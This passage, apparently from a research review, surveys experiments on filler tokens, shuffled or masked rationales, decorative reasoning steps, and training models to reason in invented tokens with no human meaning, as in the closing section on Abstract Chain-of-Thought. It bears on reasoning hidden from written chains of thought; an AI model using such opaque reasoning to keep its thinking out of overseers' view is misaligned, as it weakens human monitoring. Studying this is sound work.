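| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The models that did best without help generally gained most. Repeating the problem worked at least as well as counting for most models, but a repeated problem is not meaningless text. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a second copy lets it process the opening words with the whole problem in context. Filler can also sharply reduce accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 53.2% to 31.8% on the expressions when the prompt included a count to 100, but rose to 68.3% with ten copies of the problem.

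A reader of the post suggested that telling the model the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem" might simply make it try harder. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. With the explanation but no filler, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with the plain prompt. With filler but no explanation, it was 50.4%, and with the numbers described as distractors, it was 51.1%. Ellipses and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked about as well as counting. So the filler itself raised accuracy, and the choice of filler made little difference for this model.

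Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt could not tell whether filler helped with anything else. It apparently also helps with questions that chain several facts together, which Greenblatt tested in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026). Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on chains of two facts and from 18% to 34% on chains of three. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on chains of two and from 5% to 7% on chains of three. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so its scores depend on a workaround.

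Jang and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the pattern that stronger models gain more. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with no solved examples, and the smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 points. But this is the best result from six kinds of filler and many lengths, so it has the same problem as the best of 160 random strings. A small model's choice between A, B, C and D may also shift with the prompt's layout, which has nothing to do with extra computation. Beyond 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, about what guessing would give.

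### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues studied open models, whose internal activations they could read. They chose tasks with a clear intermediate value, and each prompt included five solved examples with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without → with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54 → 72 | – |
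| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give one letter of a name the model has to recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

In Greenblatt's tests, DeepSeek V3 gained only 1 to 2 points from counting, but its accuracy on the equations nearly doubled. A model's response to filler on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its response on another. Greenblatt gave Kimi K2 an easier version of the equations because it did worse on the original.

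The activations are consistent with parallel work. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. On the equations, the intermediate values were spread over the dots but appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

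To check that the model used this content, Brauer and colleagues ran it on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored activations at the 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. The activations therefore held information specific to each question, even though the dots were identical.

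The order of the filler also mattered. On the task with one remembered fact, scrambled numbers or letters worked about 10% less well for DeepSeek V3 than ones in their usual order. This is some evidence against using random tokens, even as filler.

### Random numbers, animals and fruit

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* shows in much more detail how the choice of filler matters. The researchers tried 17 kinds, including counting, digits of pi, random numbers, random strings like "xQ7 bR2", and lists of animals, fruits and colours. Each filler was the same sequence for every problem, so it could not carry information about the answer.

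On four-digit multiplication, filler made of random numbers or digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples, but raised it when the prompt included ten solved examples with the same filler. In five comparisons with ten examples, random numbers raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The kinds of filler that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to give the best results with them. Perhaps the examples show the model that an answer follows the filler, so it no longer treats the filler as text to interpret or continue.

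At one of the lengths tested, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler tokens lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, and the average change across all 17 was a drop of 1.8 points. With ten examples, all 17 kinds raised accuracy, by 2.1 points on average. With ten examples and 100 filler tokens, the average gain was 0.8 points, and five kinds lowered accuracy.

Most kinds of filler lowered the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, even when the prompt included examples. With ten examples and no filler, it scored 90.6% on the multiplications. Fibonacci numbers raised that by 1.5 points, but random numbers lowered it by 16, random strings lowered it by 89, and lists of animals or fruits reduced it to zero. After the word lists, the model could still multiply, but it abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs. The software running the model also affected accuracy, since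 the same model scored 99.3% without filler through a commercial service.

The researchers then compared 13 models with a single kind of filler, counting to 100, and ten examples. These are six of them:

| Accuracy (%) | Arithmetic: no filler | Counting | Multiplication: no filler | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
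| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Almost every kind of filler improved Opus 4.5's accuracy, and none reduced it. Random strings raised its accuracy on arithmetic but not on multiplication. The arithmetic result is the clearest case of random tokens making a model more accurate without written reasoning.

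The largest gain in the full comparison, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, is probably an artefact. The model often ignored the instruction and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining ones were probably for easier problems. They could measure this effect with Opus 4.5. When it produced its own counting, it reasoned in writing in 61% of replies, and the other replies were 67.4% accurate. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, which stopped nearly all written reasoning, accuracy was 57 to 58%.

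It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the model working on the question during the filler. Without examples, counting before the answer raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. The model still scored 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question or anything else before them. The filler must then have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Brauer and colleagues used other models and tasks, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it shows that a gain from filler is not by itself evidence of hidden reasoning.

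### Sonnets and countdowns

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) describes tasks on which models did better with meaningless text than with written reasoning, though not because the text was useful. The researchers tested 16 models on nine benchmarks in which the model has to work out a rule from examples that show only inputs and outputs. In one problem, the list 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 becomes 53, 73, and the rule is to keep whatever follows the first zero. Averaged over the benchmarks, direct answering was 5.1 points more accurate than CoT.

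One possible reason is that a rationale puts distance between the examples and the answer, which might make the pattern harder to continue. To test this, the researchers had models recite sonnets or count down before answering, which put roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens of irrelevant text where the rationale would have been. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, which supports the explanation.

But on two of the benchmarks, models that had recited or counted were still more accurate than models that had reasoned, even when the irrelevant text was longer than a normal rationale, so the reasoning itself must have done some harm. The researchers also moved the models' rationales in front of the examples, so that the rationales no longer separated the examples from the answer. Accuracy rose considerably but stayed below that of direct answering.

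The models often inferred the wrong rule in their written reasoning. On a problem like the one above, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a complicated and incorrect rule about numbers larger than their neighbours. That rule gives 89, 21, 53, 40 for the list in the question, but the model gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93. It had apparently picked up the pattern without being able to state it.

On these tasks, writing a sonnet before the answer hurt performance less than writing a rationale, but writing nothing was best. These results don't contradict the gains from counting, because the models were older, had to produce the irrelevant text themselves, and were given examples that contained none of it. Filler was also less reliable for Qwen3-235B when the prompt had no examples of how to use it.

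### How filler compares with written reasoning

Many of these experiments did not include a CoT condition. Where the CoT score is missing, the table uses 100%, the highest possible score, so the recovered share shown is a minimum.

| Task and model | Gain from filler (points) | Gain from written reasoning (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, specially trained small model | 34 | 34 | 100% |
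| 2SUM-Transform, specially trained small model | 14.9 | 16.4 | 91% |
| Chain of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 29.9 | at most 68.9 | at least 43% |
| Four-digit multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.0 | at most 28.2 | at least 35% |
| Arithmetic expressions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.2 | at most 54.2 | at least 20% |
| Competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 45.4 | 13% |
| Two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 3.0 | at most 78.9 | at least 3% |
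| Algebra word problems, 175-billion-parameter model of 2023 | 0 | 15.3 | 0% |

Filler tokens can fully replace written reasoning on a puzzle with independent parts if the model has trained to solve that puzzle with filler. Without such training, filler recovers a substantial part of the gain from written reasoning only on short calculations and in some models. Claude and Gemini models benefit most consistently, several open models benefit on particular tasks, and GPT-4o and earlier OpenAI models show no clear benefit.

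The competition problems are the best comparison for ordinary mathematics, because Greenblatt also measured Opus 4.5 on them with written reasoning. The model solved 90.6% when it could write up to about 12,000 tokens first, compared with 51.0% after counting to 300. Counting further left accuracy about the same, at 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000.

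## How much of the benefit survives when the reasoning text is scrambled?

A milder test than filler tokens keeps the rationale but damages it. Researchers take a finished rationale for the question the model has to answer, shuffle it, shorten it or change its numbers, then make the model answer immediately. The model only has to get an answer from existing reasoning, without producing any of its own.

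### Shuffling words and sentences

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, used two models, a generator that writes the rationale and a probe that reads it. The probe received the question, the rationale and a request to reply with only the letter of its answer. Wang and Wei took its most probable letter as the answer, so the probe could not reason in writing. Deleting sentences that state the answer, such as "the correct option is C", made little difference to accuracy.

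The main experiment used Qwen2.5-14B as the probe and a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the generator. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Each score covers three samples of 500 questions.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy (%) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale (direct answering) | 50.9 | 0 |
| All words shuffled | 66.5 | 47 |
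| Two-word blocks shuffled | 76.5 | 78 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.1 | 98 |
| Intact rationale | 83.9 | 100 |

Putting the sentences in random order lowered the score by less than a point. Shuffling every word made the text impossible for a person to follow, but still preserved nearly half the gain. When Wang and Wei instead shuffled the rationale in pairs of neighbouring words, keeping each pair intact, more than three-quarters of the gain remained.

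Their own measure, gap recovery, starts from the shuffled words instead of from direct answering:

gap recovery = (accuracy with blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) ÷ (accuracy with intact rationale − accuracy with shuffled words)

For two-word blocks this is (76.5 − 66.5) ÷ (83.9 − 66.5), or 57%. For three-word blocks it is 72%, which implies an accuracy of about 79% and a recovered share of about 85%. Wang and Wei conclude that a rationale helps mainly through its vocabulary and which words are adjacent, and that the order of its argument helps very little.

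The block size needed varies across models and tests. Wang and Wei tested four pairings of generator and probe on MMLU-Pro, a logic test and a medical exam. Blocks of two or three words closed more than half the gap in eight of the twelve combinations. The other four, including both MMLU-Pro experiments in which Qwen2.5-14B or GPT-4o mini read its own rationales, needed blocks of five or eight words. When the probe had to write a number instead of choosing a letter, short blocks again recovered most of the gain on GSM8K, but MATH-500 needed longer ones.

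### Shuffled words are not random tokens

One of the questions gives P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A ∪ B) = 0.9, and asks for P(A ∩ B), the probability that both events happen. The generator's rationale adds 0.8 and 0.5 to get 1.3, then subtracts 0.9 to get 0.4. After shuffling, the words include only two numbers that were not in the question, 1.3 and 0.4. A probability can't be 1.3, so a reader could guess the answer without following any argument. (The probe actually chose 0.2 when it read the fully shuffled version.)

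Scrambled reasoning text still contains the words and results that a model generated while working on the problem. Random tokens from general text would contain neither the results nor the right vocabulary, and tokens from solutions to other problems would contain the wrong numbers.

Wang and Wei tested part of this difference by replacing the rationale with a Wikipedia passage on a similar topic, cut to the same length. On average, the passages did not improve accuracy, and they sometimes slightly lowered it. But the search covered only about 12,000 paragraphs, so the best match for a specialist question may often have been poor. The control shows that loosely related prose is not enough, but not whether shuffled rationales help because of their vocabulary or the results they contain.

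*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) included random text in the same comparison. Three large models first solved problems from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond with written reasoning. Each then read a damaged version of its own rationale, followed by the words "Thus, the answer is", and had to complete the sentence. When given no rationale at all, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 46% of the AIME problems without those words, because it reasoned from scratch, and none with them.

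| Accuracy (%) | AIME: OLMo 3.1 32B | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPQA: OLMo 3.1 32B | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| Uniformly random tokens | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 49.5 |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 47.5 |
| Its own tokens, shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 44.4 | 56.1 |
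| Its own words, shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Its own lines, shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 55.6 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Intact rationale | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 58.1 | 71.2 | 78.8 |

On the science questions in GPQA, shuffling the words of a model's own rationale preserved 42 to 71% of the gain from the intact rationale. Wang and Wei's figure of 47% falls within that range. On AIME, the shuffled words preserved between two-thirds and all of the gain. Random tokens produced almost none of the gain on either test, and mostly lowered accuracy on GPQA. With random tokens, GPT-OSS gained 8.5 points on AIME, about a tenth of the gain from its real rationale, but lost 7.6 points on GPQA.

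The random words are the closest match in these experiments to "random tokens from the training distribution", because they follow the word frequencies of reasoning text. It isn't clear whether Chen and colleagues took the frequencies from each rationale separately or from all of them together. Resampling words from one long rationale would keep most of its common numbers, so accuracy should have been close to that of the shuffled version. Accuracy collapsed instead, so the frequencies probably came from many rationales. In that case, the random words looked like mathematical reasoning but lacked the numbers of the problem at hand.

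In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares a model's written reasoning to mumbling words to jog one's memory. In his view, the particular words hardly matter, though related ones may help. This would explain why shuffled words still work. But on hard mathematics, the contrast between 78% with a model's own words and zero with random ones suggests that the choice of words matters a great deal.

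Programming is an exception to several of these findings. Chen and colleagues say that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point in all three of their subjects, but it lowered programming scores by 2 to 10 points. Shuffling all the words lowered OLMo's score from 56% to 0.3%, below its score with no rationale. A rationale for a programming problem often contains draft code, which stops working when its lines or words are reordered. Random text also appeared to help DeepSeek, whose score rose from zero to about 20%. But the set includes easy problems, so the zero probably means that DeepSeek failed to write usable code in that condition, not that it couldn't solve any of the problems.

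### Is the model just copying the answer?

A long rationale usually gives its answer several times before it ends. One AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The rationale finds the bases 21 and 49, adds them to get 70, and repeats 70 through several rounds of checking. A model can find that number even if the lines are out of order.

Chen and colleagues tested this by masking parts of GPT-OSS's rationales, which means replacing characters with a black square.

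| Change to the prompt | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Letters masked | 96.0 |
| Answer masked | 73.3 |
| Letters and answer masked | 68.1 |
| Question removed | 89.3 |
| Question removed, answer masked | 63.7 |
| Question removed, letters and answer masked | 18.8 |
| Digits and answer masked | 0.0 |

The model did almost as well without the question, so it must have been reading the result from the text rather than solving the problem again. Masking the answer lowered accuracy by only 18 points, since a nearly finished calculation remained. In the problem about bases, for example, the model would still see 21 + 49 and only have to add them.

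Masking the digits removes both the answer and every number it could be worked out from, so a score of zero is unsurprising on a test where all the answers are whole numbers.

Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-OSS was not simply copying answers, because false ones did not mislead it. They inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%, so the model was not just picking the most frequent answer. But the false answer was always the same number and had no connection to the calculation, so a model could easily have ignored it.

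Smaller models do copy. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on GSM8K problems they had already solved. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Rationale | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6 |
| Wrong steps, correct answer | 100 |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 7.6 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 |

The model ignored correct working when a wrong answer followed it, but could partly use the same working when there was no answer to copy. When Liu shuffled the steps but kept the one containing the answer last, accuracy recovered 99% of the loss caused by a full shuffle. Most of these models' apparent tolerance of disorder comes from having a number in the right place. They usually copied a number if it was presented as an answer, but did so much less often if it was introduced by "Note:".

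This behaviour weakens as models get larger. Liu found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more selective. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer when correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer in only about 1% of cases.

Wang and Wei's results also suggest that copying is not the main explanation in larger models. When they deleted the correct answer's value everywhere in the rationale, including inside equations, accuracy dropped moderately, but most of the gain remained. Replacing it with another option's value lowered accuracy further, though the probe seldom chose the replacement. As with the masked AIME answers, some rationales would still have contained everything except the last calculation.

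Models depend on the stated answer in factual questions too. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested the Qwen3 models on questions that require several facts, giving them the source passages along with the damaged rationale. Replacing the answer in the rationale with the title of an irrelevant passage made 40 to 64% of correct answers wrong, compared with only 5 to 16% when steps were deleted. The models gave the inserted title as their answer in 28 to 42% of cases, even though they could have found the right answer in the passages.

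### When do the words matter?

In the masking experiment, the words in a rationale added little as long as the question and the numbers were there, but became important when the model had less other information. GPT-OSS scored slightly higher on AIME with every letter masked. With both the question and the answer removed, however, masking the letters lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 18.8%.

Wang found something similar using the opposite approach. A model rewrote each rationale in a short and a long version with the same calculations. In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, gets 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The short version is only a few equations, such as 6 + 8 = 14 and 14 − 5 = 9, while the long version explains each step in a sentence. Accuracy was usually 1 to 4 points higher with the long versions than with the short ones. When Wang replaced every number with a placeholder, this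 advantage typically about tripled. For Qwen3-4B on one set of word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points.

Without numbers, the short version is a row of placeholders joined by plus and minus signs. The long version still states that the boy gave some toys away and doubled what was left, and the model can take the numbers from the question. Wang treats this as a stress test, since text full of placeholders is unlike anything a model normally reads. Together with the masking results, the test suggests that words and numbers can partly substitute for each other.

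Rationales can be very brief and still help. When Wang and Wei had a model reduce each sentence to a phrase of 5 to 15 words, the rationales became 85 to 90% shorter but kept nearly all of their benefit on MMLU-Pro and the medical exam. Wang cut rationales from 300 words to about 27 with no detectable loss on 300 problems.

Another of Wang's experiments separates the effect of content from that of length. Six models received rationales, based on the official GSM8K solutions, that ended before the final calculation so that the models could not copy the answer. A rationale averaging 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over direct answering. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Real reasoning of about 139 words beat the padded version in every model, by 2 to 25 points.

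Filler did not replace the longer reasoning, though for Mistral 7B it recovered about a sixth of the difference between the short and the longer rationale. The filler was added to real reasoning, so this experiment can't show what filler would do alone. The tests with counting and dots measured that. Correctness also mattered, since one wrong step lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 20 points.

### Steps with little effect on the answer

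If a rationale can lose most of its words, perhaps it can also lose whole steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the model right after that step and made it answer. They compared the model's confidence in its eventual answer with and without the change. They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The average size of the two effects is the step's True-Thinking Score.

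Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 89.8% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 39.4% when they are not. The effects are 0.002 and 0.006, so the score is 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. The most common decorative steps were calculations, but in some the model seemed to check its work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's rationales preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

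A step can score low and still be necessary for solving the problem. The model has to answer right after the step, so an early step can score close to zero even if the model needs it to write the later ones. For instance, working out that b + 7 must divide 56 hardly reveals that the answer is 70, but the model needs it to find the two bases. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, as we would expect. Removing steps from a finished rationale has the same limitation, because the remaining steps already contain what the model worked out in the missing ones.

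Some reasoning steps come too late to affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point where GPT-OSS 20B settled on its answer to AIME problems. Changing numbers before that point did the most damage. Text after that point had little or no effect, even where the model appeared to challenge or recheck its answer.

Other steps repeat information that the model can get elsewhere. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), models wrote out a molecule's structure from a description. Replacing a correct chemical group in the rationale with a wrong one affected the probability of the correct molecule about as little as using a synonym did. The models were more sensitive to the groups named in the description. However, the effect was also tiny for claims that the model had worked out for itself, so repetition doesn't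 fully explain the result.

### Reading a rationale and writing one

The order of the lines in a finished math solution hardly affects a model reading it, because each line already contains its result. Order matters much more when the model writes the solution. In the problem about bases, the model had to find that b + 7 divides 56 before it could list 28 and 56 as the possible values of b + 7. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models likewise ignored the steps of a supplied rationale but depended on the steps when they generated their own.

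Chen and colleagues suggest that models might one day write their reasoning steps in parallel, since they can read them in any order. Their experiments don't test this, as they acknowledge, because a model wrote every rationale in order before it was shuffled.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, used order to improve how a model writes. They trained Gemma 3 4B on logic and number puzzles with reinforcement learning, and gave correct solutions an extra reward or penalty depending on how much they suffered from scrambling:

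score = log-probability of the answer after the original steps − average log-probability of the answer after scrambled steps

A high score means reordering the steps makes the answer less likely. On five kinds of puzzles not used in training, the model reached 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when only correct answers earned a reward. The best of four other ways to reward influential reasoning reached 43.8%. With 100 problems of each kind, the 3-point lead over that method could be due to chance, and the 5-point lead over rewarding only correct answers is only somewhat more reliable.

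These results are compatible with the small effect of shuffled lines on AIME, because scrambling can make an answer less probable without changing which answer the model gives. Gemma is also much smaller than the models Chen and colleagues tested, and it worked on different problems.

The amount of text a model writes seems to matter less than what the text does. Wang collected pairs of solutions that the same model wrote to the same problem, using the same plan but different numbers of tokens. On MATH-500, the longer solutions of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average. For five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate. Where longer solutions did better, the extra text tended to check the work, while restating or elaborating made no difference.

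Zhao and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Nemotron on 300 of its own solutions, after removing the lower-scoring half of the steps. On new competition problems it wrote 488 tokens on average instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. Its output was about two-thirds as long, which is a reduction of a third, though they describe it as 66%.

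## Can a model be trained to reason in text that means nothing to people?

A model that is only prompted can use meaningless text in ways it has already learned, but training can teach it new ways, as it did for the small transformer that solved 3SUM with dots. Other models have learned from reasoning about the wrong problem, or from tokens that researchers invented.

### Search records from the wrong maze

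In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. Their parameters started at random values, so they began with no knowledge of language or mazes.

The reasoning in the training data was a record of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the cell n with the lowest value of

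f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to that cell, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. The record lists every cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes with, along with the cell's coordinates and both costs. Since A* follows exact rules, a program can check each line of a record that a model writes, which isn't possible for reasoning in ordinary language.

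The researchers trained one model on mazes and correct paths alone. For a second, they added the correct search record before each path. For a third, they shuffled the records, so each maze came with an unrelated maze's search record but its own correct path. Each model was trained on 500,000 examples, all of them mazes without loops generated by one method. The scores are the percentage of 1,000 new mazes for which the model gave a legal path to the goal.

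| Training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct search records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Search records from other mazes | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Training on the swapped records produced 105% of the gain from training on correct ones. The resulting model never wrote a valid record for the maze it was given. It typically started its search from the wrong cell or moved into a wall, but still gave the right path.

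When the training mazes were instead built from randomly placed walls, training on the swapped records worked much better than training on the correct ones. Accuracy was 89.1% with swapped records and 56.2% with correct ones on mazes of the same kind, and 95.4% against 62.1% on caves. The advantage remained when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training with new starting values, and when they shuffled the records differently.

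Even models trained on correct records did not reliably learn the algorithm. A model trained on records of up to 3,500 tokens solved only 16% of the mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and just over half of those solutions came with a valid record. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records for mazes with randomly placed walls from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

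The swapped records had the format and vocabulary of real records, and each described a legal search of some maze, so they were far from random tokens. A record of any maze shows which cells are neighbours and how costs change from one to the next, which a model trained from scratch has to learn. The records also gave the model many extra positions for computation, as filler tokens do. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't include a model trained on dots or random tokens of the same length.

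In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records. Accuracy fell at first, then rose as the share of swapped records approached 100%. They conclude that the records need to be consistent rather than correct. In a mixed set, the model can't predict whether a record will match the maze, so it may learn neither to rely on the record nor to ignore it.

They also trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a large amount of text, on 50,000 mazes. This gave a different result:

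| Training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct search records | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Search records from other mazes | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, since training on the swapped records raised accuracy far above that of the untrained model. But training on paths alone did so too. The swapped records added nothing to that gain, while correct records added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. This may be because the small models had to learn how a grid works from the records, whereas Qwen3-8B already knew enough to learn from the paths.

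### Wrong digits and broken order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 long maths solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. In some versions of the data they changed the content of the steps, and in others they rearranged, removed or added steps. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

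| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Intact solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and its content hardly does. They point out that training on solutions with wrong answers lowered the average score by only 3.2 points. But training on intact solutions had raised it by only 9.6 points, so the wrong answers removed a third of the gain. The average also gives a lot of weight to small tests. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% was a difference of three problems.

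A model can learn which digits are right even when 70% of them are replaced by random ones, because the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time and each wrong digit about 7%. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the model learns to write random numbers. The collapse to 2.7% is therefore evidence that some of the content has to be right.

Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain, even though the write-up after the reasoning stayed intact. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the model wrote nine times as much as before training and used words like "wait" 45 times as often. It had picked up the style of long reasoning, but its average accuracy was 53.5%, lower than before training.

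This result doesn't necessarily contradict the maze result, where reasoning about the wrong problem worked well, because the two experiments test different things. A swapped search record is still a coherent search, but shuffling a solution breaks the connection between its steps. Li and colleagues did not swap whole solutions between problems, though the result for Qwen3-8B suggests that doing so would not help a model that already knows mathematics.

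### Teaching a model 64 new tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, researchers at IBM used tokens with no meaning at all. They added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with random numbers for embeddings, and trained the model to write up to 128 of them before its answer. They call the method Abstract Chain-of-Thought. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a question with a written rationale and an answer, and put a string of the new tokens between the rationale and the answer. In the first round, they choose these tokens at random.
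2. They train the model on this text but block the answer's access to the rationale. The new tokens can draw on the rationale, while the answer can draw only on the question and the new tokens.
3. They take the rationale away. The model writes a string of new tokens from the question alone, and the researchers train it on the question, that string and the correct answer.
4. They repeat this twice, with the model now choosing the new tokens in both stages.
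5. They finish with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, another model grades the answers from 0 to 10, and training makes the attempts with above-average grades more likely.

The second step creates a bottleneck. Let X be the question, C the rationale, Z the string of new tokens, Y the answer, and H the model's activations at the positions of the new tokens. Then

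I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

where I measures how much information two things share. In words, the answer can't get more from the rationale than the activations carry. In the first round the tokens are random, so they contain no information about the problem, but the activations at their positions can. The model learns to use those positions as storage.

The scores below are for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The token counts cover the whole output, including the answer.

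| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Answers only | 85.8 | 394 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 |
| Written reasoning | 89.8 | 1,522 |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 |
| New tokens, steps 1 to 4 | 88.0 | 173 |
| New tokens, all steps | 90.8 | 144 |

The fully trained model scored within 2 points of the best verbal model and wrote 11.6 times fewer tokens. It did slightly better than the verbal model on general requests and on questions that require combining several facts. The results were similar for Qwen3-32B, which scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 95.0% for verbal reasoning.

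Before reinforcement learning, the new tokens closed 55% of the gap between training on answers only and training on written reasoning. This is the fairest comparison in the table because the answers-only model had no reinforcement learning. The gap is only 4 points, so the percentage is rough.

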